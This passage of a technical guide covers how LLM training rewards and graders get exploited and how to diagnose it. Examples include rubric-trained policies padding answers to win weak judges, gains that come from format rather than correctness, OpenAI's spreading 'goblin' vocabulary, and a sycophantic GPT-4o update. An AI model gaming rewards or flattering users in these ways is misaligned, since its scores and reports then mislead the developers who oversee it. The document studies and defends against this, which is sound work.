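| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 38.4% |
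| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 26.6% |
| Strict tag | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 9.2% |

The model had actually solved 28.0% of the problems. A developer who used the strict extractor before training, then took the last number in each response as the answer after training, would report a 17-point gain even if the model hadn't changed.

Using the same extractor throughout doesn't separate better formatting from better answers if training changes the format. In one run, the researcher used the strict extractor to assign the reward. The strict score rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while the share of replies with the tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. About 24% of the tagged replies were correct at the start and 30% at the end. If that share had stayed at 24%, wider use of tags alone would have raised the strict score to 21.3%, accounting for two thirds of the gain. When replies were graded by their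 last number instead, accuracy rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%.

The rise from 10% to 27% is a real improvement for a program that reads the tags, since nearly three times as many answers are usable, but it would be wrong to report it as better mathematics. The lenient extractor has the opposite weakness. Longer solutions contain more numbers, so a policy may match the correct answer more often just by writing more.

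### Rewarding the form without checking the answer

Sometimes a reward that ignores the answer still produces more correct answers. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained mathematics models with GRPO without using the reference answers. Their format-only reward gave 1 point if a solution followed the usual conventions and its answer was a valid mathematical expression, and 0 otherwise. A second version added a reward for length. If $x$ is the solution's length as a share of the maximum, the length reward is

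$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

With $p$ at 0.5, the reward peaks at 1 for a solution half the maximum length and falls to −1 at the full length. A solution in the wrong format could never earn more than 0 in total. The comparison run rewarded only correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics, in percent:

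| Starting model | Before training | Correct answers rewarded | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

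Rewarding format and length together matched or beat rewarding correct answers on three of the six models and came close on the others. More than half of the 3.8-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from two extra problems on the 30-problem AIME 2024, so the lead is less impressive than it looks. When only format was rewarded, the two smaller Qwen models gained about 90% as much as they did with correct answers. Llama gained 59% as much and Mistral 44%, so for these two models the correct answers provided information that format didn't.

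Xin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made over 85% of its improvement in about the first 15 training steps, when the format-only and correct-answer runs were almost indistinguishable. After that, the format-only run levelled off. They conclude that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and that training mainly brought it out. They also found that, with 64 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, the untrained model solved 94.0% of the problems at least once and the model trained on correct answers solved 94.4%.

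The untrained model was already near the maximum in that comparison, so training could raise the figure only slightly. On AIME 2024, where there was more room to improve, training on correct answers raised the figure from 63.3% to 73.3%. This is a gain of three problems, too few to show that the model had learned anything new, but it doesn't support the claim that nothing changed.

Researchers also disagree about how much of such a gain comes from simply learning the expected format. The strongest support for a large share is the finding by Liu and colleagues, told earlier, that removing an unfamiliar wrapper from the prompt recovers most of the apparent gain without training. Xin and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for their own case. They sampled answers to MATH-500 and measured both accuracy and correct format:

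| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct format | Correct answer | Correct answers per 100 in the correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7 |
| Format rewarded | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8 |
| Correct answers rewarded | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9 |

The last column assumes that an answer in the wrong format never counted as correct. On that assumption, putting more answers in the right format explains about 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained from the format reward, but only about 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained from rewarding correct answers. The rest of each gain came from more successful solutions. The 85% figure is higher because it counts all of the model's early gains as format gains, including any that came from better working alongside the new format.

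Xin and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gains. The Qwen models might have seen the test problems in their early training, so the researchers added three sets of problems that they considered free of such leaks. On these sets, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 5.2% to 14.6% after training with the format reward and to 16.3% after training with correct answers. Other researchers had traced gains from random rewards to clipping, a step in GRPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. With clipping turned off, the format-and-length reward still raised average accuracy on the original tests to 55.0%.

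These results don't show that format is a safe substitute for answers in general. Xin and colleagues expect little benefit for a base model that isn't already strong at the task. The design of the reward also matters. With an earlier version that kept rewarding extra length, 52.9% of outputs hit the length limit by step 54, and accuracy dropped sharply.

As a control, a developer can train a second copy of the model for the same number of steps with a reward for format alone. If this copy does as well as the first, the reference answers have added little so far. Another control, which takes less compute, is to give the original model clearer instructions or a few worked examples and measure how much of the gain this recovers.

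Tests before and after training need the same decoding settings. When Xin and colleagues always took the most probable next token, training on correct answers seemed to add 23.8 points on MATH-500, from 50.8% to 74.6%. When they sampled with some randomness, it added 12.3 points, mostly because the untrained model started at 61.7%. In the GSM8K study, a run rewarded on the last number went from 26.5% to 32.5% with sampling, but from 46% to 32% when the model always took the most probable token. The second pair of scores comes from only 50 problems, marked differently from the first, so the drop may be partly chance. Even so, a developer could have reported the same training as a gain or a loss by choosing which pair to use.

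### Rubrics leave room for padding

Many tasks have no single answer for a program to match. Developers increasingly grade these with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt, such as "Lists at least three symptoms". An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is more specific than asking the judge for an overall score, but the model being trained can still learn to satisfy the criteria without writing a better answer.

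In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Only the judges differed, so any gap between the two scores came from the judging.

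The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

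Results on HealthBench, an outside test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, were consistent with this. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

Most of the wrongly credited criteria fell into a few patterns. For example, a judge gave credit when the answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a claim. Both judges made nearly the same mix of errors, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

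The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human science experts, using an average F1 score on which 100 is perfect. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.3, GPT-OSS-120B 80.1, and GPT-4o mini 74.5. The evidence against the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, is therefore convincing, but some of the errors attributed to the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may be the panel's own.

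A more accurate judge also can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show why:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
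| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Over the same run, average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, including formatting and disclaimers, and only 8.6% to criteria about errors or unwanted content. The trained model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the second. Adding material was the easiest way to raise the score, and the extra material contained more false claims.

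When judging without a rubric, the panel had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it made the panel more likely to prefer the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once and didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would fix the problem. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight concerned errors and unwanted content, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, as expected if their explanation is right.

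A panel of three frontier models is expensive, so they also propose a diagnostic that needs no other judge. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in front of it. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are, per token, for the same policy with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A $\Delta$ near zero means the policy writes much the same way whether or not it can see the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward was highest at or near the end. A developer could therefore use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training. But $\Delta$ measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it probably can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

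Researchers can also plant a known bias in a judge, so they know the correct answer when they test detection methods. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces such a testbed and an automated method that looks for hacking in the training rollouts.

### How leaderboards adjust for style

Public leaderboards face the same question when people vote for the better of two answers. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that then ran the site, announced a correction for style in August of that year. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. They start from the Bradley-Terry formula, with each model's strength $\beta$ in place of an answer's score, and add differences in style:

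$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

The list $z$ holds the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The weights $\gamma$, estimated from the votes, show how much each difference matters. For length, the difference is

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

The length term is the difference between two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. Any part of the votes that the style terms can explain no longer counts towards a model's strength.

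Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard. On that leaderboard, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Correcting for length, Markdown and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Correcting for Markdown alone moved o3, which often answered without it, from ninth to fifth.

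The correction can remove real quality along with style. A careful explanation is often longer because it contains more, but the regression adjusts for length whether it comes from content or padding. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and call for randomised experiments. Scale AI's results point to a similar problem, since users preferred answers that took longer to load. Few people enjoy waiting, so the preference probably reflected something else, such as an impression of thoroughness.

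Arena still uses this approach. According to its *FAQ*, the ranking formula includes extra features for style control, and the code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it added corrections for two other biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

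A developer could fit the same regression to votes on a model before and after training, but it works less well with two versions. If the trained version nearly always writes the longer answer, the developer can't tell from the votes whether people prefer the model or the length. Arena has hundreds of models with different habits, which makes the effect of the model easier to separate from the effect of length. With two versions, it is better to change the format directly and ask for new votes.

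### A short protocol

Before training, the developer should set aside questions that the policy won't see, and save the untrained model's answers to them. At regular intervals, the current policy answers the same questions with the same prompt and decoding settings. Both the training grader and a second check that isn't part of the reward score these answers. For the invoice reader, the second check can compare the totals with known values. For open-ended answers, it can be a stronger judge from another company. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and records the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Because one judge may be stricter than the other, an increase in this share is more informative than its size.

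If the score has risen, the developer can convert both sets of answers to the same plain format and score them again. A program should do the conversion where possible, so that nobody rewrites the content. This is the same paired test that developers use on graders before training, applied to a claimed improvement.

| Result | Most likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises, but the second check stays flat or falls | The policy is exploiting the training grader | Stop, and return to the version that did best on the second check |
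| Both rise, and the gain remains in plain format | The content has improved | Keep the new version if it also meets the output contract |
| The gain disappears in plain format | The grader was rewarding presentation | Correct the grader, unless the readers want that presentation |
| The strict extractor's score rises, but a tolerant extractor's doesn't | The model has learned the answer marker | Report a higher contract pass rate, and don't claim better reasoning |
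| Better instructions or a format-only control recover most of the gain | Training mainly brought out existing ability | Compare the cost of training with the cost of a better prompt |
| The rubric score rises, but people or judges without the rubric prefer the old answers | The rubric omits something important | Add criteria for errors, padding and irrelevance |

Sampling error can produce any of these patterns when the test is small. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points with 150 questions and about 3 with 1,000. Whatever the scores, someone should also read a few dozen answers on which the two checks disagree. In Su's case, 40 of the 47 answers that GPT-4o accepted lacked the reference, so even a small sample would have revealed the problem.

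## Tracing a format change to its cause and removing it

A model that begins to wrap its JSON in code fences may have picked up the habit in training, but a new line in the system prompt or a fault in the serving software can cause the same symptom. Those outside causes take less time to check than a training run, so an investigation should go in this order:

1. Run the old and new models on the same fixed prompts, and count how often the format appears in the raw text, before any parser touches it.
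2. Restore the old system prompt, chat template, decoding settings and parser one at a time, and count again. (A chat template turns a conversation into the single text that a model reads.)
3. If only the model accounts for the change, run its saved checkpoints on the same prompts to find where the format began to spread.
4. Compare the rewards of training rollouts with and without the format on the same task.
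5. Edit the format into some answers and out of others, and score both versions. Step 4 shows only a correlation.

### Faults outside the model

Serving software alone can break the output format that a program expects. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot, on vLLM, a program for serving models. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the same model on vLLM produced 218.

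The engineer then built the prompt text by hand and sent it straight to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault lay in how vLLM used the chat template. vLLM had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model often carried on in plain text instead of calling a tool. When an earlier message was empty, a stray piece of code ended up in the prompt. The parser also discarded usable calls because their identifiers looked like "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2". The fixes brought the number of valid calls to about 1,000 without retraining the model. Moonshot has since released a tool, announced in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, that lets anyone hosting its models check their set-up against reference scores.

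Some serving faults look just like training effects. In August 2025, a server misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into some of Claude's English replies and syntax errors into its code, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Training had caused similar language mixing in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but here undoing the server change solved the problem. Anthropic's usual evaluations had missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

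In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in Claude Code, the company's coding tool: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning, and a length limit in the system prompt. The changes reached different users at different times, which made the decline look random. Engineers identified the length limit as harmful by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a wider set of evaluations, and the same method works for a format change.

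A developer who uses a model through an API can do the first two steps but has no access to the checkpoints or rewards. Erol (2026), in *GPT-4.1 (2024-12-01-preview) regression*, reported that after weeks of reliable output, GPT-4.1 had started returning all its Python code on a single line, though Erol's team had changed nothing. The logic was still right, but Python needs the line breaks and indentation. In the forum thread *Gemini responds with structured / JSON-like output only when Function Calling is enabled*, a developer described ordinary chat replies suddenly becoming JSON-like. A second developer in the thread had the same problem on two websites and switched to a competitor.

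Even a dated version may not prevent this. A developer using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o reported in *Chat Completion responses suddenly returning malformed or inconsistent JSON* that field names had started to go missing, move or change spelling. OpenAI replied in the thread that the output was still valid JSON and that JSON mode had never guaranteed particular fields. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why a reliable structure changed overnight. The causes of these three changes are not public, so the changes aren't evidence of reward hacking. Chishti and colleagues observe that providers publish release notes but rarely disclose what has got worse.

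### From a checkpoint to a cause

A developer who controls the training can also look there for the cause. In an example with invented figures, the invoice reader's contract pass rate falls from 98% to 71% after 500 steps of training. On 500 fixed invoices, with everything else unchanged, the old model puts 10 replies in code fences and the new one 145. The saved checkpoints fence 2% of replies up to step 200, 10% at step 300, 20% at step 400 and 29% at step 500. The training log shows that the developers added a reward model for clarity at step 200.

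They next look at 1,000 rollouts from around step 300:

| Invoices | Fenced replies | Their average reward | Bare replies | Their average reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 0.92 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Hard | 20 | 0.52 | 580 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| All | 100 | 0.84 | 900 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The overall difference of 0.30 overstates the fence's effect, because the policy uses fences mostly on easy invoices, where any reply scores higher. On invoices of equal difficulty, the difference is 0.12. A program then adds a fence to 300 bare replies and removes it from the 100 fenced ones, leaving the JSON unchanged. The average reward rises by 0.09 when the fence is added and falls by 0.09 when it is removed, and both changes come entirely from the new reward model. The fence itself therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.12. The other 0.03 comes from something that accompanies the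 fence, perhaps more correct totals. If the edits had not changed the reward, the fence would have been "hitchhiking", as Soubki and colleagues call it, and replacing the reward model might have achieved little.

Formats that only a language model can rewrite are harder to test. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE*, which introduced the double-rewrite method, that a single rewrite can be badly misleading. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model whose scores should not depend on the first letter. Comparing the reviews directly made an opening vowel appear to lower the score, because only those reviews had the added typos. Using a single rewrite gave the same false result, because GPT-4o corrected the typos while changing the opening. With two rewrites, the estimated effect stayed near zero however many typos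 they added. The method assumes that the accidental changes are the same in both directions. It would fail if a rewriter added facts along with headers but kept those facts when it removed the headers.

The most direct way to confirm the suspected cause is to restart training from step 200 without it and see whether the fences stay rare. Developers may also want to know which rollouts caused the habit, but current methods for finding them are unreliable. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use a nonsense word by adding a reward bonus for it. In two of three runs, methods designed to find the responsible rollouts did no better than ranking training steps by the size of their updates.

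In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the rollouts that had earned the bonus made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen rollouts had no effect. But across runs with identical settings, the habit ended up appearing on anywhere from 40% to 100% of the test prompts, so a developer should repeat a retraining test with several random seeds.

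### How creature words spread through OpenAI's models

The best-documented case from a commercial model concerns vocabulary, and it broke no parser. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched, and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the level alarming.

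The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, which implies about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other ChatGPT responses.

The system prompt could explain part of that, so OpenAI looked at the training rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

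OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. For example, they could have doubled from 2% to 4% of answers with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.04% without it. For a rare trait, equal proportional growth means an equal rise in log-odds, as we would expect if training had strengthened a single tendency that both conditions share.

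OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through reused data. The reward favours a playful style, and some high-scoring answers contain goblins, so goblins become more common in the rollouts. When developers fine-tune a model on some of these rollouts, it learns by imitation to use the words with or without the Nerdy prompt, and its own rollouts contain more of them. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

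OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so a rise of 175% could mean 11 mentions per million answers instead of 4. It also doesn't give the number of datasets or how much higher the outputs with creature words scored. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with the grader favouring the creature words in 16 of them. A grader with no preference would favour the words in at least 16 of 21 independent datasets only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

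A more serious gap is that OpenAI reports no edit test. Answers with goblins may have been more playful overall, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the reward favoured the word itself. It is also unclear how much of the spread came from reward training and how much from the reused examples. Even so, the concentration of mentions, the reward comparison and the growth during training are together strong evidence that the Nerdy training was the main source. A code fence could spread in the same way, from answers written for a chat window into replies meant for the accounting program.

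### A rewarded style that broke a contract

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller run in which a rewarded style did break a contract. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write tools, each consisting of Python code and a JSON schema that names the function to call. If that function is missing from the code, no program can use the tool. The share of tools with this fault fell from 23.4% at step 1 to zero at step 5, then jumped to 13.5% at step 6.

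The outputs showed that the policy had begun to split its code into several helper functions, and that the schema named a function that wasn't among them. Helper functions had accompanied high scores in the preceding steps, and the LLM judge's prompt favoured code divided in this way. The researchers had also updated the evaluator, a model that tried out each tool, just after step 5. That update seemed an unlikely cause, because tools that reached the evaluator still answered 5.26 of 8 test questions, compared with 5.44 before.

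Tam and colleagues also blame a mismatch between two graders. A tool with a missing function got nothing from the verifier but could get half credit from the judge. This is a design flaw, but it's a doubtful explanation for this run, since they say such rollouts ended before they reached the judge. They changed the judge's score for this fault to zero and told the judge to check the function name, but they report no rerun that tests this change alone. They also recommend logging each kind of contract failure separately. In this run the fault rate was zero at step 5, so the log gave no early warning, but at step 6 it showed which part of the contract had broken.

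### What each repair leaves behind

| Repair | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add a prompt instruction | The habit, in any request sent without the instruction |
| Roll back to the old model | The faulty reward and data, which the next training run may use again |
| Remove the reward | The habit at its current strength, and any examples of it in reused data |
| Filter the data | The current model as it is, and any examples the filter missed |
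| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | Little, if the reward and data are clean, but the new run may develop other habits |

A prompt instruction takes effect immediately. OpenAI added one to Codex when employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins in early tests. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids the model to mention the six identified creatures, or any other creature, unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back. The command works only because the habit is still in the model.

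Such an instruction can also hurt performance. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code allowed 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but a wider set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic removed the limit after four days.

Rolling back is almost as quick. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users, and it began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward. Restoring the old model didn't fix the training process, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to change that too.

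Rolling back also loses whatever the new version did better. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, found that going back after a successful upgrade can cause far more regressions than the upgrade did. The old version may also not be available for long. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications replaced models that providers were shutting down. In 14 of 180 confirmed cases, the application had failed silently, including one meant to identify dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

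Once the format no longer affects the score, the reward stops strengthening the habit but doesn't weaken it either. Further training can penalise the habit, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls, so *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) goes too far in calling an exploit permanent once a policy has found it. Preventing an exploit is still easier than removing it. Before training, the same study tested its draft reward with deliberately bad answers and found three exploits, including one that gave full marks to fluent reasoning that computed nothing.

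Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, provide the best comparison of data repairs. Preference training had given OLMo 2, an open model, an unsafe behaviour that appeared in 7.6% of test answers. They ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how closely each matched the unwanted change in the model's internal activity, altered the data and retrained from the checkpoint before preference training:

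| Change to the data | Unsafe answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 72.5% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% | 72.0% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% | 72.9% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% | 68.5% |
| Swap them in the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7% | 68.2% |
| Remove all data from four overrepresented source models | 1.2% | 74.2% |

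Swapping removed more of the behaviour than deletion but lowered the mathematics score by about four points. Random swaps lowered it by about the same amount, so the loss probably comes from reversing so many preferences, whichever pairs they are. The last row comes from a variant of the ranking method that did best at this task. The same analysis showed that preference training had taught OLMo 2 to put section titles in bold, but Xiao and Aranguri didn't try to remove that habit. A simple search could find the pairs affected by bold text.

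OpenAI used several of these repairs on the goblin problem. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 used those words less once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it launched without the Nerdy personality. The first measurement was in November, about four months before OpenAI retired the personality. Comparing rewards then might have exposed the cause before GPT-5.5's training began, when cleaning the reward and the data would have been enough.
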